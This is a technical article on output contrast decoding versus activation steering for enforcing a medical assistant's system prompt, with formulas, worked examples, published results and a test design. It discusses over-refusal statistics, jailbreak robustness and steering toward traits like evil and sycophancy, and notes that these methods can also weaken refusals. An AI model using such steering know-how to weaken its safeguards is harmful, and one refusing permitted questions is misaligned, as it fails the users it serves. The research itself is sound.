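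In PREADD, the sign of $a$ depends on whether the developer wants what the prefix describes. To make film reviews more favourable, Pei and colleagues used a prefix describing very positive sentiment and set $a$ to 2. To reduce toxicity, they used a prefix describing threats and profanity and set $a$ to −1. After conversion, these two settings have the same strength. They also warn that the text tends to break down when the magnitude of $a$ exceeds 2.5, mostly with wanted prefixes. That limit converts to a strength of 1.5 for a wanted prefix and 2.5 for an unwanted one, so text seems to break down at considerably lower strengths with wanted prefixes.

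ROSE's rule takes a little more work, because its two coefficients don't add up to 1:

$$z^{+} - a\,z^{-} = (1-a)\left[z^{+} + \frac{a}{1-a}\left(z^{+} - z^{-}\right)\right]$$

The bracket contains the standard formula. The factor in front shrinks every score, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, just as raising the sampling temperature does. At $a = 0.5$, the effect is equivalent to a temperature of 2. Zhong and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token, so the factor didn't change their results, but it would change the output for anyone who copied the formula and sampled.

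The conversion also explains why ROSE has a narrow range of useful settings. Zhong and colleagues tried values of $a$ from −0.5 to 1.1. On a test of safe choices, results improved up to 0.7 and had worsened by 1.1. An $a$ of 0.7 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 2.3, and 0.9 to an $\alpha$ of 9. At 1, a token's score depends only on the difference between the prompts, however improbable the token is under either of them.

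The published results for Self-CD confirm the conversion. Shi and colleagues describe subtracting probabilities, but their formula applies softmax afterwards, which suggests that they subtract logits. At $a = 1$, the scores from the safety prompt cancel out, leaving only the scores the model gives without a system prompt. Llama 2 7B refused 38.0% of harmless questions both at that setting and with no system prompt. It refused 54.4% with the safety prompt and 10.0% at the recommended setting of $a = 2.5$. Removing the safety prompt therefore accounts for more than a third of the improvement, and the contrast accounts for the rest.

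### A three-token example

The next token of CareCompanion's reply can be "Sorry", "Sure" or a junk token, such as a fragment of a foreign word that makes no sense here. The logits in this example are invented:

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, positive prompt | 2 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Logit, negative prompt | 0.5 | 3.5 | −6 |
| Difference | 1.5 | −1 | 3 |
| Probability at $\alpha = 0$ | 38% | 62% | 0.3% |
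| Probability at $\alpha = 1$ | 86% | 12% | 3% |
| Probability at $\alpha = 2$ | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| Probability at $\alpha = 3$ | 62% | 0.1% | 38% |

With the system prompt alone, the model will probably answer the question. At a strength of 1, the logits are 3.5, 1.5 and 0, and the model will probably decline. *CONCOR* (2026), which studies the same formula in models that read images, analyzes it one pair of tokens at a time. The change in the odds between two tokens depends on the gap between their differences. Each unit of strength adds 1.5 to the logit of "Sorry" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "Sure", so it multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.

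The junk token also gains points as the strength increases: 3 per unit, twice as many as "Sorry". It is very improbable under both prompts, but about 36 times as probable under the positive prompt as under the negative one. For "Sorry", this ratio is only 8. The formula raises the ratio to a power that grows with the strength, so a high enough strength outweighs the junk token's tiny starting probability. In this example, the chance of "Sorry" peaks at 91% at a strength of about 1.5. Beyond that, increasing the strength mostly makes the junk token more likely.

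Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, and nearly all of them are improbable at any given step. Their exact probabilities hardly matter in ordinary use, so there is little reason to expect the ratios between them to mean anything, and some will be large by accident. Pei and colleagues saw the effect of this at high steering strengths, when "nonsensical" tokens gained a lot of probability.

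The damage depends on how the software picks a token. If it always takes the token with the highest score, it picks the junk token only once the strength passes 3.3. If it samples, even the 3% chance at a strength of 1 is serious, because a 100-token reply with that risk at every step would have a 93% chance of containing at least one junk token, which could disrupt the rest of the reply.

### The plausibility cut-off

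The usual remedy comes from Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues' contrastive decoding. Before applying the contrast, the software keeps only the tokens that are reasonably probable under the positive prompt:

$$\text{keep token } i \text{ only if}\quad p_i^{+} \;\geq\; \beta\,\max_j p_j^{+}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fraction, often 0.1. The software sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. In the example, "Sure" is the most probable token under the positive prompt, at 62%, so the limit is 6.2%. This keeps "Sorry", at 38%, and removes the junk token, at 0.3%. At a strength of 3, the probability of "Sorry" then rises from 62% to 99.9%.

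Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a cut-off of 0.1 to classifier-free guidance in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* and found modest gains. *LoopCD* (2026) uses the same value in two of the methods it compares. The cut-off has to use the probabilities from before the contrast. Nucleus sampling, a common setting that keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability, wouldn't remove a junk token that had already reached 38% after the contrast. Pei and colleagues suggest applying it before the contrast, where it works much like the cut-off.

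*DoubtLess* (2026) aims to shorten a large model's written reasoning. It runs a second model with a prompt for brief reasoning and a prompt for verbose reasoning, then adds the difference between the two sets of logits to the large model's own. The large model's unmodified probabilities, rather than either of the contrasted outputs, determine which tokens are allowed. The software also restores the original scores of the token that ends the reasoning and the token that ends the text, because a contrast that favours brevity could otherwise cut the reasoning off.

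A cut-off also limits how much the contrast can change the output. When the model gives one token more than 91% under the positive prompt, a cut-off of 0.1 rules out every alternative, because the others share less than 9%. If CareCompanion gives "Sure" that much probability as its first token, no contrast strength can make it begin with "Sorry". The cut-off therefore blocks the contrast in the cases where the system prompt has failed most clearly.

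Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the problem in *Please refuse to answer me!*. They asked Qwen3-8B, without a system prompt, a harmless question about killing an opponent in a video game. The most likely first token of the reply was "I", the start of a refusal, with a probability of 60.8%, followed by "As" at 20.7% and "It" at 16.1%. The two openings that led to an answer, "Kill" and "Sure", had probabilities of 0.87% and 0.41%. A cut-off of 0.1 times the highest probability would exclude both. Qi and colleagues use a looser 0.01, which would admit "Kill" but still exclude "Sure".

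The cut-off can improve results by itself, because it prevents the model from sampling unlikely tokens. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) therefore tests it without any contrast, on models that read images. As $\beta$ rises, the sampled answers get closer to those from always taking the most probable token. A developer who adds contrast and a cut-off together can't tell which one helped, so it's worth also running the cut-off alone. *CONCOR* instead runs four contrast methods with and without the cut-off.

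### Choosing the negative prompt

The simplest choice is to use no negative prompt. Sanchez and colleagues do this in their standard tests, where the unprompted run begins with only the last token of the prompt. The contrast then strengthens whatever the positive prompt says, which is convenient for a short instruction such as "Keep it short". But a long system prompt like CareCompanion's contains a role, a tone, a list of tasks and several prohibitions, and the contrast exaggerates all of them. An input without a system prompt may also look different from a chat model's training conversations, and the difference between the outputs would then include the effect of the unusual format.

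A default line such as "You are a helpful assistant" avoids the format problem. The contrast isolates what CareCompanion's prompt adds to ordinary assistant behaviour, and the developer can use the same line for every product. However, the model may start to refuse permitted questions too, as Dong and colleagues found with this line.

For prompts that contained explicit rules, Mu and colleagues tried a narrower contrast. Their negative prompt left out only the detailed rules and kept the rest of the system prompt. For CareCompanion, the negative prompt would describe the same medical assistant without its ban on other topics, so the contrast should mainly strengthen the ban.

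Instead of just leaving out a rule, the contrasting prompt can explicitly ask for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. Users of image generators have long done something similar. According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), they commonly use either an empty prompt or a list of faults such as "bad quality, deformed". For a model that is too eager to help, leaving out a rule may hardly change the logits, while an instruction to answer everything could change them a lot.

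Zhong and colleagues compared several reverse prompts and found that the more a prompt worsened the model's behaviour when used on its own, the more ROSE improved it. A developer can therefore screen reverse prompts with little effort by running the model under each one and checking that it misbehaves as instructed. A model with thorough safety training might refuse to follow a reverse prompt. Its logits under the two prompts would then be similar, and contrasting them would have little effect.

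It is also easy to make the opposite prompt too broad. One of Zhong and colleagues' reverse prompts asks for an assistant that is unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest as well as unsafe. Using it as the contrast pushes the model towards helpfulness and honesty as well as safety, which may be welcome but doesn't isolate safety. Another of their prompts replaced the key words with nonsense about a pineapple-scented juggler. It worked better than no negative prompt, but less well than the carefully written opposite. The nonsense prompt may have helped because it has the same length and sentence structure as the original, so these features cancel out.

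Qi and colleagues tried negative prompts of increasing severity on the video-game question. To extract the model's tendency to refuse, they subtracted its logits without a system prompt from its logits with one. They then removed this tendency from the original distribution. With a prompt that put helpfulness ahead of safety, the probability of "Kill" reached 33%, and the most probable token was "It". With the bluntest prompt, "Please refuse to answer me!", "Kill" reached 90% and "Sure" 10%. The blunt prompt probably gives a purer signal, since it mentions only refusing, but it may also give a larger one. A larger difference at the same strength acts like a smaller difference at a higher strength, so a fair comparison of negative prompts would adjust the strength for each.

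For CareCompanion, these findings support using the same pair of prompts that suits activation steering, which is two copies of one system prompt with opposite closing instructions. The negative prompt is explicit enough to produce a clear difference, and a developer can write the pair once and try both methods.

### Changing the prompts from one request to the next

Both prompts are ordinary text that the software reads again for each request. If the clinic decides that CareCompanion may also answer questions about insurance, the developer edits a sentence in each prompt, and the change applies from the next reply. With activation steering, the developer would first have to compute a new vector.

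The software can also choose the negative prompt automatically. One version of PREADD keeps a bank of 1,000 highly toxic sentences and, for each request, uses the one closest in meaning to the user's text as the unwanted prefix. This steers the model away from the kind of toxicity most likely in that context, instead of toxicity in general. A CareCompanion version might choose between a negative prompt for diagnoses and one for political questions.

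The strength still needs checking after a change of prompts, because the new pair may produce a larger or smaller difference. The software can also vary the strength within a reply. MTI, one of the methods in *LoopCD*'s comparison, applies guidance only at tokens where the model is uncertain. For every task, it creates the negative side by adding "OUTPUT ERROR" after the text so far.

Swapping the two prompts reverses the direction of the push. ROSE and Self-CD each keep one direction for every request, so ROSE can make a cautious model refuse harmless questions, and Self-CD can weaken refusals that should stand. Qi and colleagues choose the direction separately for each of the first few tokens. Their method, AdaCD, runs the model with "Please refuse to answer me!" and without any system prompt. It pushes towards refusal if two conditions hold:

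- The top token under the refusal prompt must also rank first without it. Qi and colleagues express this as a threshold on a ratio, but at their setting of 0.9 only first place qualifies.
- The highest probability without the refusal prompt must be at least 0.9 times the highest probability with it.

If either condition fails, the software pushes away from refusal. The video-game question shows why the second condition is useful. Even without the refusal prompt, the model's most probable opening was "I", so the first condition might well hold, but "I" had a probability of only 60.8%. If the refusal prompt makes the model nearly certain of its opening, 60.8% is too low to meet the second condition, and the software pushes away from refusal.

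AdaCD applies softmax to the difference in logits and then adds or subtracts the resulting probabilities, so its strength of 4.5 has no equivalent $\alpha$. Three models using AdaCD refused an average of 19% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, compared with 48% when the steering always pushed towards refusal. They also refused an average of 99.6% of malicious requests, compared with 97.5% when the steering always pushed away from refusal.

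## Why the same pair of prompts gives two different interventions

The two methods can change the reply differently even when they use the same pair of prompts. Activation steering adds one average difference in activations in the middle of the network, while output contrast adds a new difference to the logits at every token.

### From activations to logits

The simplest case to analyse is a steering vector that the software adds after the last layer. To get the logits for the token at position $t$, the model multiplies its last activation $h_t$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Real models normalise the activation just before this step. Ignoring that, adding $\alpha v$ gives

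$$W(h_t + \alpha v) = z_t + \alpha W v$$

The term $\alpha Wv$ doesn't depend on $t$, so it shifts the logit of a given vocabulary token by the same amount at every position in the text.

Output contrast has a similar form:

$$z_t^{+} + \alpha\left(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-}\right) = W\left(h_t^{+} + \alpha d_t\right), \qquad d_t = h_t^{+} - h_t^{-}$$

Output contrast is therefore equivalent to activation steering after the last layer, with a vector $d_t$ that changes at every token. Comparing $d_t$ with the average $v$ shows what averaging leaves out:

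$$\alpha\left(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-}\right) = \alpha W v + \alpha W\left(d_t - v\right)$$

A constant steering vector adds only $\alpha Wv$, while output contrast also adds $\alpha W(d_t - v)$, which depends on how the two prompts' effects differ at the current token.

Suppose that, at a strength of 1, CareCompanion's steering vector adds 1.5 to the logit of "Sorry" and subtracts 1 from that of "Sure". At the start of a reply about quantum mechanics, this matches the change output contrast made in the three-token example. But suppose the reply already reads "Sorry, I can only help with", and "Sorry" has a 0.1% chance of being the next token. The constant vector still adds 1.5 to its logit, which raises that chance to about 0.4%. At a strength of 4, the chance rises to 29%, and the model may well start apologising again mid-sentence. Output contrast would probably do very little here, because both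 runs are conditioned on the same half-finished apology and predict similar continuations.

In practice, the software usually adds the vector at a middle layer. For small changes, the result is approximately

$$z_t' \approx z_t + \alpha J_t v$$

where $J_t$ records how strongly each logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. This sensitivity varies from token to token, because the later layers are nonlinear and combine the activation with information from the rest of the text. A constant vector in the middle of the network therefore doesn't produce a constant change in the logits. The formula is also only a rough guide at strengths high enough to redirect a reply, and it leaves out the effect of the vectors added at earlier positions.

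### A prompt as token-by-token steering

How much averaging loses depends on how much the difference varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this variation. They take a reply that the model wrote under a steering prompt and run the model on it twice, once with that prompt and once without. At a chosen layer, the activations in the two runs are related by

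$$a_t^{\text{prompted}} = a_t^{\text{plain}} + \Delta_t$$

This is true by definition, since $\Delta_t$ is simply the difference between the runs. It means that any prompt amounts to activation steering with a different vector for every token. Two assumptions would reduce prompting to a single constant vector:

- Every $\Delta_t$ lies along the same direction.
- Every $\Delta_t$ has the same length.

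Heyman and Vandeputte find a shared direction plausible because earlier work has found directions in the activations that control behaviour, but their measurements contradict the assumption of equal length. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the length of $\Delta_t$ at layer 16 varied greatly over the reply. It was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering. On some other tokens, the prompt barely changed the activation. They found similar results for other traits and models.

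The same measurements may explain why steering works well at middle layers. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, an earlier study had chosen to steer at the last layer where the prompt made a large new contribution, or at the layer just after it. By that point the prompt has presumably made most of its changes to the activations, so adding a single vector can reproduce much of its effect.

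These measurements are of activations, and a large change in an activation doesn't guarantee a large change in the logits. Still, they make it unlikely that averaging loses only a small part of the difference.

### Learning when to steer

If the constant strength is the problem, the software could compute a separate strength for each token. Heyman and Vandeputte call their versions of this Prompt Steering Replacement models. The rule is

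$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\lambda(h_t)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h_t) = \max(0,\ w\cdot h_t + b)$$

Training sets the vector $v$, the weights $w$ and the number $b$. If $w\cdot h_t + b$ is negative, the software does not steer at token $t$. This is gated steering, but unlike Herbster and colleagues' gate, this one is trained to imitate a prompt.

The current activation plausibly contains enough information for this. A token receives information from the prompt through attention, and the attention weights depend partly on the token's own activation. If the prompt stays the same, the activation should therefore contain a good deal of information about how strongly the prompt will affect the token.

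For each personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 questions with five instructions that encourage the trait and sampled 10 replies to each combination. They discarded replies that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the replacement models learned only from successful prompting. One training objective brings the steered activations close to the prompted ones. An alternative makes the prompted reply more likely without requiring the activations to match. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors on the same data with the same objectives, which isolates the benefit of varying the strength.

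The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at the strength where each produced text as coherent as prompting did. The trained methods in the table use the activation-matching objective.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
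| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, training a constant vector instead of taking the average difference added between 14 and 29 points to the score. Varying the strength from token to token added another 9 to 25. Steering at every layer improved the scores further and nearly removed the advantage of varying the strength. Constant strength is therefore only part of the reason the standard method scores lower.

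The later layers seem to compensate for some of the mismatch. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a constant vector at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. A few layers later, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. Steering had also begun to cause larger changes at the same kinds of token as the prompt did. This fits the role of $J_t$ in the derivation, since the later layers turn a constant vector into a change that varies by token.

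Format instructions, such as writing without commas or answering in JSON, were harder to replace with steering. Across four models, prompting succeeded 62% to 86% of the time, single-layer replacement models 55% to 66%, and trained constant vectors only 11% to 19%, compared with 7% to 12% without steering. Both steering methods used the objective that makes the prompted reply more likely. The constant vectors may have done badly partly because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength at 1 for both instead of searching for a better value.

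For several of these instructions, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's effect didn't lie along a single direction. Some instructions also contained a number, such as how many sections to write, and one vector can't represent every possible number. When Heyman and Vandeputte excluded instructions with such details, replacement models that steered every layer outperformed prompting on three of the four models. Combining a single-layer replacement model with the prompt raised success on the full set to 83–93%.

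On AxBench, which tests steering towards 500 concepts per model, the all-layer replacement scored 0.871 out of 2 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075, and the average difference at one layer scored 0.178 and 0.322. On Gemma-2-2B, the replacement produced answers that were less relevant to the question than prompting did. A token-specific strength wasn't always necessary. On Gemma-2-9B, a trained constant vector at one layer scored 0.903, and the token-specific version scored 0.900.

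### The same contrast in two places

The replacement models show the effect of varying the strength, but both versions change activations. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, tested the effect of location by applying one contrast either to activations or to logits. Their method, LoopCD, works on looped transformers, which pass each activation through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. The state after one pass, $h_1$, gives a weaker prediction than the state after the last pass, $h_R$. LoopCD amplifies the difference between them:

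$$h' = h_R + \alpha(h_R - h_1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad z' = z_R + \alpha(z_R - z_1)$$

The activation version adds the difference between the two states before running any layers that follow the loop. The logit version runs those layers on both states, then contrasts the resulting logits.

This comparison is about the amount of computation, not how well either method makes a model follow a system prompt. Both versions compute a new difference for every token instead of using a stored average. Only the effect of adding a difference before or after the remaining layers applies more generally.

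Liu and colleagues measured how far each version moved the probabilities from the model's ordinary prediction at a strength of 1. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences in bits, which are zero for identical predictions:

| Model | Layers after the loop | Contrast in activations | Contrast in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Huginn | 2 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
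| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 0.046 | 0.105 |

When applied before the final layer, the activation version changed the output less than the logit version did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to damping by each later layer. When applied after the final layer, the activation version changed the output more. The same strength can therefore produce interventions of different sizes, even when the software scales the same pair of states.

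According to the simple derivation, contrasting activations and contrasting logits should give exactly the same result in Ouro, where no layers follow the loop. They differ because the derivation ignores normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard length, so only a change in its direction reaches the logits. Contrasting activations therefore mostly changes the ranking of the tokens. Contrasting logits also scales all the logits up or down together, like a change of temperature.

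To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues removed the temperature-like part from the logit version. They compared Ouro-1.4B's answers on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test about choosing how a passage continues. The activation version's answers differed from the reduced logit version's on 205 questions and from the full logit version's on 508. Neither version was better overall. At a strength of 0.5, changing the activations improved Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on these questions by 1.73 points and changing the logits improved it by 0.76, but the logit version did better on science questions.

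Huginn shows another risk of working with activations. It starts its loop from random numbers, and much of that noise remains after the first pass. The later layers keep the noise from affecting the logits, so the first state still works well as a reference for contrasting logits. But contrasting activations amplifies the noise. Contrasting activations lowered Huginn's average accuracy by 0.58 points when the reference was the first state, and raised it by 0.83 points when the reference came from the sixth pass. Similarly, an accidental difference between two contrasting prompts may enter the steering vector even if the later layers would have kept it from affecting the logits.

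Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, also tried guidance in two places. Their models gradually refine random vectors into a block of text. Contrasting predictions with and without the preceding text made the output sharper whether the contrast was applied to the vectors or the logits, but it worked better on the vectors. These models generate text so differently from a standard transformer that the result is only a loose analogy for steering one.

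### Using a logit contrast to correct activations

A developer can also combine the two methods by using the difference in logits to decide how to change the activations. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) does this for questions where a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training. The researchers examined 500 such questions by applying $W$ to the activations at every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but wasn't the final prediction. In 128 of these, it lost its lead only at the end of the network. They attribute the loss to feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time and seem to store facts.

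For each new token, CoRect works as follows:

1. The software runs the model on the full input and again on the general instructions alone. For the last few layers, it computes how much the full input raises the log-probability of each possible next token, and averages the results.
2. It takes the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether they occur in the document. It favours those that the last layer attends to, and picks one as the target.
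3. It looks for feed-forward blocks whose output lowers the target's logit. If $u_l$ is the block's output and $w$ is the target's row of $W$, these are the blocks where $u_l \cdot w < 0$.
4. It corrects the output of each such block:

$$u_l \leftarrow u_l - \alpha\,\frac{u_l\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If a block contributes −3 along the target's direction, CoRect with a strength of 1 changes this to 0, so the block no longer opposes the target. A strength of 2 changes it to +3, so the block promotes the target.

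Across six question-answering tests, CoRect had higher average accuracy than CAD, a form of output contrast that compares predictions with and without the document. The margin ranged from 1.9 points on Llama 3 8B to 7.5 on Mistral 7B. CAD remained competitive when the documents contained deliberately altered facts, scoring 80.1% to CoRect's 79.3% on Llama 3 8B. But on one set of ordinary questions, CAD reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 33.5%, while CoRect raised it to 56.3%.

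These results don't isolate the benefit of changing activations, because CoRect also selects its target with an attention score that CAD lacks. Ma and colleagues made a closer comparison by holding the target fixed. Outputting the target token directly was less accurate than correcting the activations on every model they tried. In one example, forcing the target produced "Ciff Richard", whereas correcting the activations produced "Cliff Richard". With the correction, the model can still produce a different token when the target is a poor fit.

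Ma and colleagues' derivation assumes that the later layers pass a correction on unchanged, which amounts to replacing $J_t$ with $W$. Under that assumption, the correction always raises the target's logit. The damping that Liu and colleagues measured suggests the assumption is crude. A correction at one layer can also change what later feed-forward blocks do.

### What the derivation predicts

A constant vector is applied with the same strength at every token. It should therefore over-steer where the system prompt would have changed little, such as in the middle of a settled sentence or throughout a reply to a permitted question, and under-steer where a reply could go either way. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of personality traits, raising the strength too far could lower both the trait score and coherence. Constant vectors applied at every layer seemed more prone to this than token-specific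 ones.

The two methods should also fail differently at very high strengths. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ dominates the steered activation, which after normalisation points almost along $v$ whatever the text is. The logits then become nearly the same at every position, and the model should start repeating itself. This argument is exact only for a vector added after the last layer, but the repetition loops in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering run fit it. In output contrast, the difference $z_t^{+} - z_t^{-}$ still varies with the text at high strengths. That method is more likely to fail by producing a junk token, unless a plausibility cut-off removes it.

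Output contrast can only amplify what the prompt already does. If the two prompts produce the same logits, output contrast has no effect at any strength. If the positive prompt backfires, as the instruction to avoid toxic text did in Pei and colleagues' experiment, output contrast makes the failure worse. Even a helpful difference must be large enough to overcome the model's existing preference. At a strength of 0.5, Liu and colleagues' logit version improved accuracy by 6.4 to 13.3 points on the fifth of science questions where the model was least certain, but by at most 0.4 points on the fifth where it was most certain. For CareCompanion, output contrast should therefore work best where the system prompt nearly succeeds.

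A constant steering vector is computed from earlier examples, so it doesn't depend on whether the system prompt is currently affecting the model. If a jailbreak makes the model disregard the system prompt, the difference between the two prompts' logits should shrink, while the steering vector keeps its full length. This could make activation steering more robust, though the jailbreak may also change $J_t$ and therefore the vector's effect.

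As a reply grows, the two runs in output contrast share more text, so their predictions should become more alike and the contrast should weaken. This can be harmless once CareCompanion has begun its apology, but if the reply has begun to explain quantum mechanics, the contrast may fade just when it is needed to redirect the reply. Long conversations should also weaken the contrast, to the extent that the system prompt loses influence. A constant vector continues to steer the reply, which could correct one that started badly or distort one that was already going well.

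The closest evidence on longer text comes from LoopCD, which addresses a different problem. Liu and colleagues found that strengths near 0.5 worked best for scoring multiple-choice answers, but generating text required about 0.2 to 0.3. At a strength of 1, Ouro-1.4B lost 20 points on a mathematics test and 22 on a programming test. They attribute this to early changes in the text that compound. Output contrast between prompts could do similar damage in the first few tokens, even if the difference fades afterwards. Recording the size of $z_t^{+} - z_t^{-}$ at each position in the reply is an easy way to check whether it fades.

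## How to set up a fair test between them

A fair test of the two methods on CareCompanion uses the same prompts and the same amount of tuning for both, and compares them at settings where their text is equally good. It would be simpler to run both at a strength of 1 and count the refusals, but the result would mean little because the two strengths multiply different quantities.

### The same prompts for both methods

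Both methods can use two copies of CareCompanion's system prompt with opposite closing instructions. The developer should write the positive copy as well as possible, because it also serves as the baseline. For activation steering, averaging over about 100 questions is probably enough, judging by Hao and colleagues' results.

Differences in the data could easily decide the result. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for ten concepts from two equal-sized sets of examples. One set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group of topics. On a scale from 0 to 2, a simple vector based on averages scored 0.565 with the first set and 0.306 with the second.

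The developer also has to decide which system prompt the steered model receives. Output contrast always includes the positive prompt, because it starts from $z^{+}$. Tests of activation steering often leave the prompt out. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte gave the instruction only to the prompted model in their personality tests. If the vector were tested without the prompt, output contrast would have the advantage of the whole system prompt. CareCompanion needs its system prompt anyway, so both methods should use it. At a strength of 0, both then reduce to the same baseline, the positive prompt alone. A separate run with the vector but without the prompt would show how much the vector does by itself.

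Each method also needs a control that changes the model by a similar amount but in a meaningless way. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. When Turner and colleagues tried this on GPT-2-XL, a random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector did, but the text looked much the same as before, so a large change in the probabilities is poor evidence that a method is steering the text. For output contrast, a nonsense negative prompt like the one Zhong and colleagues tried can serve as the control.

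### Equal tuning, on separate prompts

Activation steering has more settings to search than output contrasting. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a full sweep took 110 steered runs, while steering only at the three layers with the highest d′, a measure of separation, took 15. With the best way of building the vector, the shorter search recovered all of the best layer's improvement in the median case.

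Testing 15 settings per method would be reasonable. For activation steering, these could be five strengths at each of three layers. For output contrast, they could be five strengths at each of three plausibility cut-offs. The prompt baseline should get 15 wordings.

Prompt baselines often get much less attention than this. Xenos and colleagues tuned their steering method separately for each concept but compared it with a short instruction such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." Their method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. But on Gemma-2-9B, the prompt lowered the truthfulness score from 79.5 to 71.9, so beating it there doesn't show that steering beats a good prompt.

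The questions used for averaging, the prompts used for tuning and the prompts used for the final test must not overlap. The developer should fix every setting before looking at the test results. For adversarial prompts, reserving whole types of attack for the test also helps, since new wordings of a familiar attack may be too easy.

### What to measure

The behaviour score is how much of the wanted behaviour the model shows. For written replies, it can be the share that a judge counts as showing the behaviour, or the judge's average rating. For CareCompanion, it could be Lei and colleagues' harmonic mean of acceptance and refusal rates. For questions with two possible answers, it is the probability of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one:

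$$b = \frac{e^{z_{\text{wanted}}}}{e^{z_{\text{wanted}}}+e^{z_{\text{unwanted}}}}$$

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a two-choice probability of this kind to test Contrastive Activation Addition. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't depend on which letter marks the wanted answer. But it ignores every other token, so $b$ could be 90% even if the two answers together had only a 1% probability and the other 99% went to irrelevant tokens.

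The steerability slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the behaviour scores for one prompt at several steering strengths. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 0.25. A negative slope means that the method pushes the model the wrong way on that prompt. The share of prompts with a negative slope can be compared between the two methods, but the slopes themselves can't, because their units of strength differ.

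Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a separate scoring model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the reply's $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. If the scoring model gives every token a 10% chance, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent text, but a reply that keeps repeating one sentence can also score low.

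Rating whether each reply makes sense can catch such repetition. Another language model usually does the rating. Xenos and colleagues checked theirs by asking 23 people to rate 296 replies. The people and the model ranked five methods in the same order, although the model gave lower scores for fluency. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than the exact scores.

The defence success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that fail to obtain the harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model fails to answer properly, whether it refuses them or writes nonsense. A model that writes only nonsense scores 100% on both, so the defence success rate is uninformative without the over-refusal rate.

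### Comparing at equal fluency

The developer should test each method at strengths from 0 up to the point where the text becomes incoherent, then plot the behaviour score against coherence. The developer can then compare the methods without matching their strengths.

Heyman and Vandeputte did this for personality traits. For each method, they searched for two strengths that gave coherence scores just above and just below a target, then interpolated between the behaviour scores. They used two targets, the prompt's own coherence and a lower score of 80 out of 100.

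The choice of coherence target changed the conclusion. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the average-difference vector scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80, above the prompt's 71.6, but only 34.8 at the prompt's own, higher coherence. Its apparent lead came from producing less coherent text. The ranking of the steering methods also changed, with a trained constant vector slightly behind the average-difference vector at the lower target and well ahead at the higher one.

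For CareCompanion, the natural target is the coherence of the positive prompt alone, because matching it shows how much control a method adds without making the text worse. The full curve is still worth reporting, since some developers would accept slightly clumsier replies to get fewer off-topic answers.

### How many test prompts are enough

Suppose that one method really succeeds on 50% of prompts and the other on 60%. If each method gets its own random set of prompts, the usual formula for the size of each set is

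$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Running both methods on the same prompts usually takes fewer prompts. Suppose the methods get different results on 30% of prompts, with the better method succeeding alone on 20% and the weaker one on 10%. The 0.49 in the numerator becomes $0.30 - 0.10^2 = 0.29$, and about 228 prompts are enough.

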